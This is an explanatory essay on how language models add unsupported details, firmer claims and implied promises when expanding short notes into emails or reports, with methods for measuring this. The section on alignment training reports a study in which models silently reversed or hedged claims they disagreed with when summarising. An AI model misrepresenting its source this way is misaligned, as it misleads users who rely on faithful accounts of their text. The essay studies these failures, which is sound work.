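# Elaboration drift: what language models add when they expand short notes into prose

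## What a model adds when it turns notes into prose

People often give a language model some bullets, an outline or a one-line instruction and ask for an email, a reference letter or a report. The output is longer than the input, so the model has to add content that the writer didn't supply. *Elaboration drift* is a label for the resulting gap between what the writer put in the notes, or meant by them, and what a reader finds in the expanded text.

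Take a constructed example. Someone owes a colleague, Dana, a report, and types seven words:

> report late, data problem, maybe Friday, sorry

A model might turn them into this 51-word email:

> Hi Dana, I wanted to let you know that the quarterly report is running late because of an unexpected problem with the vendor's data. I'm sorry for the inconvenience this has caused your team. I will send you the finished report by Friday and will keep you posted in the meantime.

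The email reads well, and a busy sender might send it unchanged. It differs from the notes in four ways. The mentions of a quarter and a vendor are *unsupported additions*, meaning that nothing in the notes or the agreed context backs them. The delivery date is a *strengthened claim*, because the sender gave it more tentatively in the notes. The bare "sorry" has become a formal apology, which is a *tone shift*. The closing words contain an *implied commitment*, a promise that Dana would reasonably read into the email but that the sender did not make.

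| Wording in the email | Basis in the notes | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the quarterly report" | "report" | Unsupported addition |
| "an unexpected problem with the vendor's data" | "data problem" | Two unsupported additions |
| "sorry for the inconvenience this has caused your team" | "sorry" | Tone shift, plus an unsupported addition (that the team suffered) |
| "I will send you the finished report by Friday" | "maybe Friday" | Strengthened claim, and arguably an implied commitment |
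| "will keep you posted in the meantime" | None | Implied commitment |

As the table shows, one phrase can belong to more than one kind, but the kinds are still worth distinguishing because errors in them have different consequences. Dana is only briefly puzzled if the report turns out to be monthly, but if it doesn't arrive by Friday, Dana has grounds to complain about a missed deadline that the sender never set.

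Strengthened claims are easy to miss because the topic stays the same and only the confidence changes. In an example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a radiology report listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and a model's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease. Most of the five models tested in the paper raised the certainty of a text 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Models can also weaken claims. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found that recent GPT versions added doubts and limitations to researchers' paragraphs without support from the supplied material.

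### Notes, source intent and claim units

The *notes* are the short human input, and the *expansion* is the longer text that a model writes from them. The *source intent* is what the writer wanted to convey, which the notes record only in part. Dana's colleague knows whether the report is quarterly, whose data failed and how likely Friday is, but the model has only seven words and any agreed context the sender has supplied. For instance, an earlier email with "Q3 report" in its subject line would be enough to support "quarterly".

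Liao and colleagues drew up an evidence sheet for each of 16 computer science papers, listing the method, the setup and every result, and asked 12 models to write paragraphs from the sheet alone. They then checked the models' paragraphs and the papers' original paragraphs against the same sheet. The original discussion paragraphs contained 0.38 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, a higher rate than 11 of the 12 models produced. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the papers' authors knowing more than the sheet contained. Checking prose only against notes can therefore make a person who knows more than the notes contain appear to invent a lot.

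Checking an expansion means breaking it into *claim units*, the smallest statements that can be checked on their own. The first sentence of the email to Dana holds at least five: the report is late, the report is quarterly, a data problem caused the delay, the data came from a vendor, and the problem was unexpected. How to split a text is partly a matter of choice, and a careless split can hide a change the model made. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) insist in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that "X is true" and "X is likely true" must count as different claims. If whoever splits the email and the notes drops the word "maybe", the comparison will miss that the email strengthened the claim about Friday.

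The comparison rests on *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Software uses a looser version, such as the score described in *Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) for the probability that a "hypothesis" is correct given a "premise". Human judges also apply the definition loosely. The notes to Dana only place "report late" next to "data problem", but nearly every reader will infer that the data problem made the report late.

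A strengthened claim entails the hedged note it came from, but not the other way round. For example, "the report will arrive by Friday" entails "the report may arrive by Friday", which leaves open whether it will. The same asymmetry ought to hold for whole texts. A faithful elaboration keeps everything in its source and so entails it, but the source cannot entail an elaboration that contains anything new.

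*RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) offers a rough check of this on text written by people. Its benchmark includes 102 human elaborations, on average about twice the length of their sources. An entailment classifier gave a score of 0.92 from source to elaboration and 1.0 in the reverse direction, whereas paraphrases and shortened versions scored 1.0 both ways. So even human writers add something when they elaborate. The scores are coarse, though. The shortened versions had lost a fifth of their length, so they should not fully entail the originals. Rewrites in a more formal style scored only 0.87 from source to target, lower than the elaborations, although they were just 12% longer than their sources, so the classifier evidently responds to more than new facts. With better judgements, one can measure an expansion's *support rate*, the share of its claim units that the notes support.

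### Contradicted and unsupported claims

Researchers studying machine-generated text had terms for part of this before chatbots became common. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used "hallucination" for any part of a summary that the source document does not support. *Intrinsic* hallucinations misrepresent material in the document, while *extrinsic* ones add material that is not in it.

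*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination its usual wording. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted by it. The survey's intrinsic example is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, when the source dates it to 2019. Its extrinsic example is a summary of an article about the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine, which adds that China has already begun clinical trials, though the article does not mention this.

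In terms of entailment, let N be the notes together with the agreed context, and let c be a claim unit in the expansion. Then there are three possibilities:

- N entails c, and the claim is supported.
- N entails that c is false, and the claim is contradicted.
- N entails neither, and the claim is unsupported.

Nothing in the email contradicts the notes. It would have contradicted them, on any ordinary reading, if it had blamed the delay on staff illness. "Quarterly", "vendor's" and "unexpected" are all unsupported. Strengthened claims are also unsupported, since "maybe Friday" neither guarantees delivery by Friday nor rules it out.

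Expansion should produce far more unsupported claims than contradicted ones, because short notes rule out very little. The seven-word note leaves open which report it is, whose data failed, what happened to Dana's team and what the sender will do until Friday. The longer the output is relative to the notes, the more of its claims concern things the notes don't cover. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination, likewise traces extrinsic content to models writing free-form text from an instruction or trying to fill gaps in their knowledge.

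Studies of related tasks have also found additions more often than contradictions. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark up four systems' single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 63% and 72% of each system's summaries contained extrinsic material, which the article didn't support, while 17% to 20% contained intrinsic errors, which misrepresented what the article said. Those systems are long obsolete. For early ChatGPT-type models, *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) cites a study that found unsupported content more often than contradictions, which were rare. Neither result concerns notes, but if additions outnumber contradictions when a model has a whole article to draw on, the reverse would be surprising when it has only a handful of words.

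The word "hallucination" has since acquired conflicting definitions, so it is hard to use without explaining which one is meant. *HalluLens* redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's *training data*. That makes little sense for a private email, since no training set records whose data delayed Dana's report. Liu and colleagues label each claim true, false or unknown relative to a stated source of truth, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. The vendor in Dana's email is a hallucination under the 2020 definition, but under theirs it is unknown until somebody asks the sender. The terms "contradicted" and "unsupported" avoid the problem because they describe how a claim relates to the notes, not whether it is true.

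### Additions that are true, or welcome, or both

An unsupported claim can be correct. Maynez and colleagues also had their annotators check the sentences that BBC journalists had written to introduce their own articles. They found that 76.9% of these sentences added to the article or misstated it, and nearly all of those added to it. The journalists knew the story, and one of them correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never gave the year. A model added the same year.

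Maynez and colleagues concluded that such additions are acceptable if they make a better summary and are true. But they also found that over 90% of the machine systems' extrinsic additions were false, so few met that standard in 2020. Models have improved enormously since then, and that figure should not be applied to current ones.

The difficulty of checking added details does carry over. The annotators in that study could use Wikipedia or a search engine to find out whether a detail was true. Neither would show whether a vendor's faulty data delayed Dana's report. Only the sender, or the sender's files and colleagues, could confirm that, so a more knowledgeable model is not much help here. It may know more about elections, but it can't know about this report unless someone supplies the context.

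A true addition can also be unwelcome. Even if the vendor was at fault, the sender may have had reasons not to blame a supplier in writing. Almost any sender would want "Hi Dana", though it appears nowhere in the notes. A model that added only a capital letter and a full stop to the seven words would have failed at the job.

How much addition is tolerable depends on the task. Ji and colleagues describe tolerance as very low in summarisation and in data-to-text generation (writing prose from structured records such as tables), and higher in open-ended conversation, where keeping the user engaged also matters. In *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), the judgement of added content similarly depends on the context and the expected scope of the output. When a model expands notes, that scope is often unstated. When Shu and colleagues trained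 a rewriting model, they gave a score of zero to any elaboration less than twice as long as its source, and to any rewrite with an entailment score below 0.7 in either direction. These thresholds require much more text and limit how far the content may stray, but they don't distinguish a real vendor from one the model made up.

### How expansion differs from summarising and copy-editing

Expansion has no settled place in the research literature. In *Text Generation*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 257 papers and sorted the field into five main tasks: open-ended generation, summarisation, translation, paraphrasing and question answering. Turning notes into prose is not on the list, and falls somewhere between open-ended generation, where the writer is meant to invent, and tasks that require the writer to stick to a source. Two related tasks have clearer norms.

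A summary is shorter than its source, so the usual risk is omission. Most of the recent evidence is clinical. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. An evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro listed in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* found omissions in 25 of 100 summaries and hallucinations in 2. The gap was smaller in a study of emergency department summaries by the older GPT-4, also cited in *OmitEHR*, where 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. The BBC results also show that earlier summarisers added a great deal. Current models in these settings tend to leave material out when they summarise and add it when they expand, but this is not a general rule.

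The two failures also call for different kinds of checking. As *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, an omitted fact leaves nothing in the output to verify, so the checker has to go back through the source and decide what mattered. With an expansion, the suspect words are all in the output, but the record that would confirm them is missing. Expansion can also lose content, as in the email to Dana, where "maybe" was the only word of substance lost.

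In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) describe the professional norm in copy-editing as small, targeted edits that keep the author's voice, and show a model breaking it. A student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Asked to fix only the grammar, the model removed "perhaps", added a condition about efficient implementation, and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. The reversal contradicts what the student wrote, which should happen less often when a model expands notes. But across the 86 essays in the study, the largest shifts in meaning came when the model was asked to complete or expand the text.

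Light editing can go better than this. When Liao and colleagues asked their 12 models only to polish a paragraph, none added unsupported qualifications, although that measure would not have caught a reversed comparison. But a task's name does not always match what the model will do. Google's *refine emails faster with help me write gmail* (2024) lists Formalize, Elaborate and Shorten as separate options for email drafts, and adds a fourth, Polish, which can turn rough notes into "a completely formal draft". A sender who chose Polish for the seven words to Dana would be asking the model to expand them.

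## Why expansion adds content

The seven words to Dana leave most details open, so many different emails fit them, and whoever expands the notes, person or model, has to pick one. Ji and colleagues call this a one-to-many mapping and consider it almost impossible to list every acceptable output for a given input. Even tightly specified inputs allow many outputs. The E2E dataset pairs records of up to eight restaurant attributes (name, food, price range, area and so on) with descriptions written by crowd workers. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) report an average of 8.1 descriptions per record in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*.

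The more details a model guesses, the more likely it is to get at least one wrong. If it fills in five open details, and each guess independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

But a writer doesn't have to guess at what the notes leave out. "The report is late because of a problem with the data" is a complete sentence without the vendor. The gaps in the notes explain why added details are often wrong, but not why anyone adds them.

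### What a full message implies

Expansion adds content partly because of how people read messages. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, separated what a speaker says from what the speaker *implicates*, or conveys without saying. In an example that a reference entry from John Benjamins spells out, a driver is out of petrol and someone replies that there is a garage around the corner. The speaker implicates that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the reply would be no help.

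Hearers can work this out because they assume that the speaker is cooperating. Grice broke cooperation down into maxims, and the maxims of quantity and quality matter most for expansion. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Under the maxim of quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.

How much information a message needs depends on the reader. Grice pointed out that to know what someone has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a listener must know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. The sender already knows the equivalent facts about the report, so the seven words are enough as a note to self. Dana knows only some of those facts and needs a fuller message, but the model that has to write it has almost none of them.

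The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who must either say less than the hearer wants or say something without enough evidence. A model asked for a full email is in much the same position. If it makes up a vendor, it provides the expected detail without evidence. Grice also allowed speakers to opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"), and in a draft the equivalent would be a visible blank for the sender to fill in.

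Grice wasn't sure that the maxim against saying too much was needed, but he noticed that excess information can mislead because hearers assume there was some point in providing it. Even one added word can therefore matter. When Dana reads "vendor's," Dana will assume that the sender had a reason to mention the vendor, most obviously to shift the blame. "Unexpected" suggests that the sender could not have prevented the delay. Neither suggestion is in the notes, and the sender doesn't state either outright in the email, so a check of its explicit claims would miss both.

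*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Grice's maxims to style as well, and argues that a claim should be only as confident and elaborate as the speaker's evidence warrants. By that standard, polishing alone can overstate a hesitant note.

Extra length also does little to make up for missing information. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) tested messages to models acting as builders and found that a message's length correlated only weakly with whether the builder got things right. The shortest messages were not reliably worse than longer ones.

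### Slots that look wrong when empty

An email about a delay normally has a greeting, a reason, an apology and a next step, and a competent writer feels bound to include each one. Grice recognised social maxims such as "Be polite" alongside the informational ones, and an email can seem curt without breaking any rule about information.

Some slots in an email, such as the greeting "Hi Dana", can be filled without claiming anything about the world. But a next step is a claim about what the sender will do, and the notes contain only "maybe Friday". A writer who wants the email to look finished adds "will keep you posted", which is a stock phrase but also a promise. A reference letter needs more information, such as how long the referee has known the candidate and an anecdote that shows the candidate's strengths, and three bullets of praise don't provide it.

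Slot-filling is easy to see in older text generators because their inputs were so small. *Hallucination Mitigation in Natural Language Generation from Large-Scale Open-Domain Knowledge Graphs* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) covers turning *knowledge graphs*, which store facts as subject–relation–object triples, into sentences. It cites an earlier model that received only Neff Maiava's dates of birth and death, and wrote that he was "an Albanian actor". Maiava was an American Samoan wrestler. Encyclopedia biographies usually give nationality and occupation right after the dates, and the model supplied both. One of the paper's own models received only the fact that Arthur Morry died in Brisbane, and added an age at death of 79.

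These examples suggest that genre creates slots. A model can only have learned the genre from its training text, so experimenters can test this idea by changing that text.

### Training texts that contain more than their inputs

Ji and colleagues attribute data-related hallucination mainly to training pairs whose text doesn't match the input. WikiBio, for instance, pairs the fact box of each Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence, and 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the box. Training on such pairs rewards a model for stating facts that aren't in its input.

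GraphNarrative, the dataset that Shi and colleagues built, pairs about 8.7 million Wikipedia sentences with small knowledge graphs. Unsupported material is common in these pairs, though estimates of the amount differ. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, cite averages from earlier work of 0.62 unsupported entities and 0.74 unsupported relations per pair. Shi and colleagues had three annotators check 100 pairs and found roughly twice as many, with averages of 1.163 and 1.340.

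Shi and colleagues then tested whether the noise mattered. Their program trimmed each sentence to the span linking the entities in its graph. For example, it cut "and modeled loosely after Apple's Time Machine" from a sentence about a backup program because the graph did not include Apple or Time Machine. They trained T5-large on the original sentences and, separately, on the trimmed ones, and annotators counted the unsupported items in its output for 100 test graphs.

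| Average number of unsupported items | Original sentences | Trimmed sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entities per training pair | 1.163 | 0.306 |
| Entities per generated text | 1.643 | 0.260 |
| Relations per training pair | 1.340 | 0.453 |
| Relations per generated text | 1.363 | 0.300 |

This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the training sentences and the additions fell by more than three-quarters. With the changed sentences, the model left out slightly more relations and its grammar got slightly worse. But trimming also shortens the sentences, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to write less.

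*Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) kept the noisy pairs but labelled each one with its degree of noise. The label worked as a "hallucination knob" that let the model produce versions with more or less unsupported content from the same input table. So a model can learn how much to add separately from the facts.

Noisy training data can make a model omit details rather than add them. When Dušek and colleagues corrected the E2E training records to match their texts, one system's error rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12% of attributes. Almost all of the errors eliminated were omissions, while additions fell only from 0.14% to 0.10%. However, the scoring program checked only for the dataset's own attributes, so it would have missed other invented details, such as friendly staff.

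Noise in paired data is not the whole cause either. Ji and colleagues cite work in which models still hallucinated when their training pairs had very little mismatch. Priyanka and colleagues chose benchmarks for their negligible noise and tested recent models by prompting them with a few examples from those benchmarks. The prompted models' typical fault was still unsupported elaboration.

General-purpose assistants learn from a much wider range of text than these pairs. Their training includes short requests with long answers, and a good answer usually contains much that the request did not. This probably influences how models expand notes, but the graph experiments don't test it.

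### Rewards for length and apparent helpfulness

After learning to predict text, most chat models go through *preference training*. People or other models compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer will be preferred, and the chat model learns to write answers that score well. If longer answers tend to be preferred, this training can encourage the chat model to pad.

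In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for such a preference with matched pairs of answers. They had a model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions people had asked chatbots, making it wordier but otherwise as similar as possible. The reward models and model evaluators in the study preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time, a moderate preference and much weaker than the 89.5% for answers formatted as lists. Across all five features tested, which also included jargon, flattery and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

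Their example of a lengthened answer starts with a statement that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and reductions in cortisol. The rewrite was supposed to add words without substance, but it introduced new claims. Rewarding length can therefore unintentionally reward unsupported additions.

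The preference for length isn't universal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models chose a correct solution to a school maths problem over an incorrect one. DeBERTa, an older model, chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose but only 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models all did better when the correct solution was concise. Some preference for length may also be legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want more detail and sometimes ask for it. But while a model can draw on general knowledge to add helpful detail to an answer about exercise, the detail it adds to an email about Dana's report may be invented.

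Making a model write less can also have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with the reward

adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

where tokens are words or pieces of words. With λ set to 4, every extra 100 tokens cost the model four points. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and did worse on open-ended trivia questions. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift. If the same happened with notes, a length penalty might remove the vendor from the email and leave "by Friday" sounding even firmer.

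These experiments provide causal evidence about how preference models score answers and what a length penalty did to one small model, but only suggestive evidence about drafting. None of them compared how much a model added to someone's notes with and without a reward for length. *Not What, But How* (2026) found that models of 8 to 14 billion parameters tended to be verbose, which fits the explanation but doesn't identify the cause.

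### Alignment training that overrides the source

Training for safety and good behaviour might also lead a model to depart from the text it was given. The most direct study, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tested summaries. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each. The two documents in a pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models generally treat as true in one and conflicted with it in the other. Twenty-two model versions from eight families summarised the documents, and a judge model classified a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unmodified, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer.

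Their main measure is the faithfulness rate on documents the model agrees with, minus the rate on documents it disagrees with. This gap was positive for every model, from 3.8 percentage points for a version without safety training data to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It grew most during *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. During DPO, the gap in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points. On safety-related documents, the share of that model's summaries that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

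Zahraei and colleagues also changed the training of a smaller model. Removing the safety data narrowed its overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, although faithfulness on safety-related documents improved by 7.5 points. Rebuilding the DPO pairs so that faithful summaries of disputed claims were the preferred answers cut the gap much more, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. So the preference data causes part of the problem, but the researchers caution that they can't separate the effect of DPO as a method from that of the training data.

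It is doubtful that much of this applies to expansion. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish their finding from hallucination because the models changed or suppressed content that was already there. Some of the changes were additions in the sense used here, such as inserting "falsely" or "debunked", or appending a correction. But the gap was close to zero on subjective topics, where the models had no confident belief. A model has no beliefs about Dana's report, so this mechanism can't explain the addition about the vendor.

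It is a more likely explanation when the notes make a disputed claim, such as notes for a newsletter item praising an unproven remedy. When the researchers switched to 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals nearly vanished and hedging became the main fault. If rough notes resemble these informal posts, the model is more likely to weaken the newsletter writer's claim than to reverse it.

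### People fill gaps too

Human assistants and ghostwriters also add things, so the problem may not be specific to models. Crowd workers did so in the E2E dataset, where up to 40% of the data omits or adds information. One record described a riverside coffee shop called Cotto with a low customer rating. One worker moved it to the city centre, and another changed the low rating to one star. Dušek and colleagues also cite a collection of human paraphrases in which only 61% contained all the intended facts and nothing else.

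But those workers were in nearly the same position as a model. They had a few fields, a request for natural prose, and presumably nobody to ask. An assistant who has worked with Dana's colleague for a year can ask about Friday and already knows most of the rest, so the agreed context supports much of what the assistant adds.

The reply is therefore good, but it depends more on access to information than on being human. A temp on the first day would have to guess much as the model does, and a model that could search the sender's mailbox would have less to guess about. Models can also ask questions, but not when a button turns notes straight into a draft.

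## How added content is measured

The usual way to measure added content is to split a text into small claims and count how many the source supports. For notes, the procedure has four steps.

1. Fix what counts as the source: the notes, plus any agreed context such as earlier emails in the thread.
2. Split the expansion into claim units.
3. Label each unit. It is *supported* if the source entails it, *partly supported* if the source backs only part of it or a weaker version of it, and *unsupported* if the source doesn't back it at all.
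4. Check in the other direction, by going through the notes and asking whether each one survives in the expansion at its original strength.

An expansion that conflicts with its notes needs a fourth label, *contradicted*, but nothing in the email to Dana does. If an expansion has n claim units, of which S are supported, P partly supported and U unsupported, then:

- strict support rate = S / n
- lenient support rate = (S + P) / n
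- addition rate = U / n
- note coverage = notes that survive at full strength / all notes

The email to Dana has nine claim units.

| Claim unit | Label | Basis in the notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The report is late | Supported | "report late" |
| It is a quarterly report | Unsupported | None |
| A data problem caused the delay | Partly supported | "data problem", but not as the cause |
| The problem was unexpected | Unsupported | None |
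| The data came from a vendor | Unsupported | None |
| The sender is sorry | Supported | "sorry" |
| The delay inconvenienced Dana's team | Unsupported | None |
| Dana will get the finished report by Friday | Partly supported | "maybe Friday" |
| The sender will keep Dana posted | Unsupported | None |

The expansion has a strict support rate of 2/9 (22%), a lenient support rate of 4/9 (44%), and an addition rate of 5/9 (56%). Note coverage, which checks the note's items against the expansion, is 3/4 because the expansion keeps "report late", "data problem" and "sorry" but drops the "maybe" from "maybe Friday".

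An entailment test alone would miss that loss, because the firmer claim still entails the hedged one, so the last step is also to check the claim's strength.

Coverage matters because a model can raise its support rate by writing less. "The report is late. Sorry." would score 100% for support but cover only two of the four notes. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the same weakness in their FActScore, which measures support but not coverage.

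### Choices that change the score

The score depends on what counts as the source. If the source includes the earlier email with "Q3 report" in its subject line, "quarterly" counts as supported. The strict rate then rises to 3/9, the lenient rate to 5/9, and the addition rate falls to 4/9, although the email being scored is the same.

The right source to compare against depends on the question. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, wanted to know which ideas in a peer review came from the human reviewer. They extracted three to five criticisms word for word from human-written reviews, then had models expand them into full reviews with access to the paper under review. They counted only the criticisms as the source, so a remark that a model correctly drew from the paper was still an addition. Someone checking the reviews for accuracy would have to count the paper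 as a source too.

The same experiment shows the value of reporting both support rates. GPT-4o judged whether the reviewer's criticisms implied each sentence fully, partly or not at all. In the reviews that GPT-4o had itself expanded, 26.8% of sentences were fully implied, 68.8% partly and 4.5% not at all. The strict rate was therefore about 27% and the lenient rate about 96%. Anyone who saw only the lenient rate would think the model had added almost nothing.

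Part of that gap probably comes from using whole sentences as units, because a long sentence usually contains something from the source. The email to Dana has three sentences after the greeting, and each is partly supported. Scoring by sentence gives it a strict rate of 0%, a lenient rate of 100% and no additions. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a related error. When a claim with several parts was not split, the checking model tended to accept the whole claim on evidence for one part.

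Splitting too finely also distorts the score. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that splitting has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into one claim per state, but one could also extract "California exists". Adding two such claims to the email, "there is a report" and "there was a problem", would raise its strict rate from 22% to 36% (4/11). Support rates are comparable only if they are based on the same splitting rules.

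Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. *VetScore* (2026) checked 120 segments and the claims a model had split them into, and found problems with 11, five of them slight changes of meaning. Correcting the problems hardly affected the average score. But in a nine-unit email, one mislabelled unit changes a rate by 11 percentage points.

Even when a text is split into units accurately, the split can lose what a reader would infer, such as that the vendor is to blame. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that a split may preserve the truth of a text but lose what it suggests without stating. One remedy is to count the inference as a unit, which would bring the email to six additions out of ten units.

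Min and colleagues avoided a "partly supported" label because its definition can be subjective, which lowers agreement between annotators. They preferred smaller units with a yes-or-no label. That works for "quarterly", which is easy to separate from "report", but a missing "maybe" changes the whole claim about Friday, so smaller units don't remove the need for a middle label. Some scores give partial support half a point, which would put the email at 3/9. But judge models use the middle label more than people do, as *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) found for GPT-4o, so separate strict and lenient rates are more informative than one blended figure.

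All these rates also give every unit equal weight, so a wrong "quarterly" costs as much as a promise the sender can't keep. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, deal with a similar problem in scoring answers to search queries. They list the facts that a good answer might contain, label each one "vital" or "okay", and compute:

vital strict score = vital facts fully present in the answer / all vital facts

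A sender could label notes the same way. If "report late" and "maybe Friday" were the vital notes, the email's vital coverage would be 1/2. But the score is coarse with so few notes. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) rejected the vital strict score as too harsh when there are only a few facts to find.

### Tests of support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test called *attribution to identified sources*. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with "According to P, s". The listener has to interpret s in context first. For example, in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when the album came out.

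Annotators applied the test in two stages. They first judged whether they could understand the output without seeing the source, which might have helped them guess what a vague phrase meant. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. As a sanity check, Rashkin and colleagues compared small question-answering models that received the relevant document with ones that did not. Of the answers that annotators could understand, 87.9% passed when the model had the document and 25.2% passed when it did not.

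The test can catch strengthened claims. "According to the notes, the report is late" passes, but "According to the notes, Dana will get the finished report by Friday" does not. However, annotators gave one verdict on the whole output, so an email would fail whether it had one addition or five. The definition also excludes questions, which Rashkin and colleagues left for future work. The test would not apply to "Can your team manage without it until then?", even though the question implies that the team needs the report.

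More recent methods identify which parts of a text are unsupported. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) turn a text into short question-and-answer pairs, each covering one relation, and check every pair against the source. For the email, one question might be "Whose data had a problem?" with the answer "The vendor's", which the notes don't support.

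Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, grade whole sentences in answers that cite documents. Full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. *Weighted precision* divides the total by the number of citations, and *weighted recall* divides it by the number of sentences. In their example, one sentence has partial support, one has full support and one has no citation:

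- weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75
- weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Recall is the safer measure for expanded notes because it counts a sentence with no note to cite as unsupported. A sentence that only promised to keep Dana posted would therefore lower recall, but it would not affect precision.

FActScore made splitting into claims the standard approach. Its authors worked with machine-written biographies and found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, which made the sentence too large a unit. They therefore broke each biography into *atomic facts*, short sentences with one piece of information each. For a text y with a set of atomic facts A, and a knowledge source C,

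f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

This is the strict support rate, with Wikipedia in place of the notes. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3% on this measure. Min and colleagues assumed that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't conflict with itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, but notes often don't. For example, two careful readers can disagree about whether "report late, data problem" gives a cause.

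A claim may lose its qualifications when a program splits it into atomic facts. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, a successor to FActScore, give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the sentence is scored as a whole, one wrong date makes all of it wrong, but separating out the population figure drops the date and the exclusion. TriQua keeps a core claim with its qualifiers but scores each part separately, so a claim can be partly right.

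Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested this on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already scored. Across five judge models, TriQua's scores were off by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 9 to 10 when each claim and its qualifiers passed or failed together. However, on a separate set of short claims that came with evidence, checking each claim whole worked better than any splitting method. Checking a three-sentence email whole may also work better, but it would not show the writer which words were the problem.

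TriQua's approach could treat "Dana will get the report" in the email as the core claim and "by Friday" as a qualifier. It would still miss the added certainty unless it also treated certainty as a qualifier, and the examples of qualifiers in *TriQua* are mostly times, places and conditions.

A bigger problem with using these tools on emails is that they come from fact-checking, so they look for statements that evidence can confirm or refute. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, Claimify, is designed to discard unverifiable content, and it also drops a sentence if the context doesn't settle an ambiguity in it. It might discard an apology or "will keep you posted" before scoring. A version for drafting would have to keep promises and apologies as units.

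### Checks in both directions

For text generated from data, omissions matter as much as additions. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used an entailment model to look for both. They turned each record into a plain sentence with a template. To find omissions, they checked whether the generated text entailed each of these sentences. To find additions, they joined the sentences and checked whether they entailed the whole generated text.

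In the paper's example, the records describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The method reports an omission because the text doesn't entail that Blue Spice is a pub, and a hallucination because the records don't entail anything about children.

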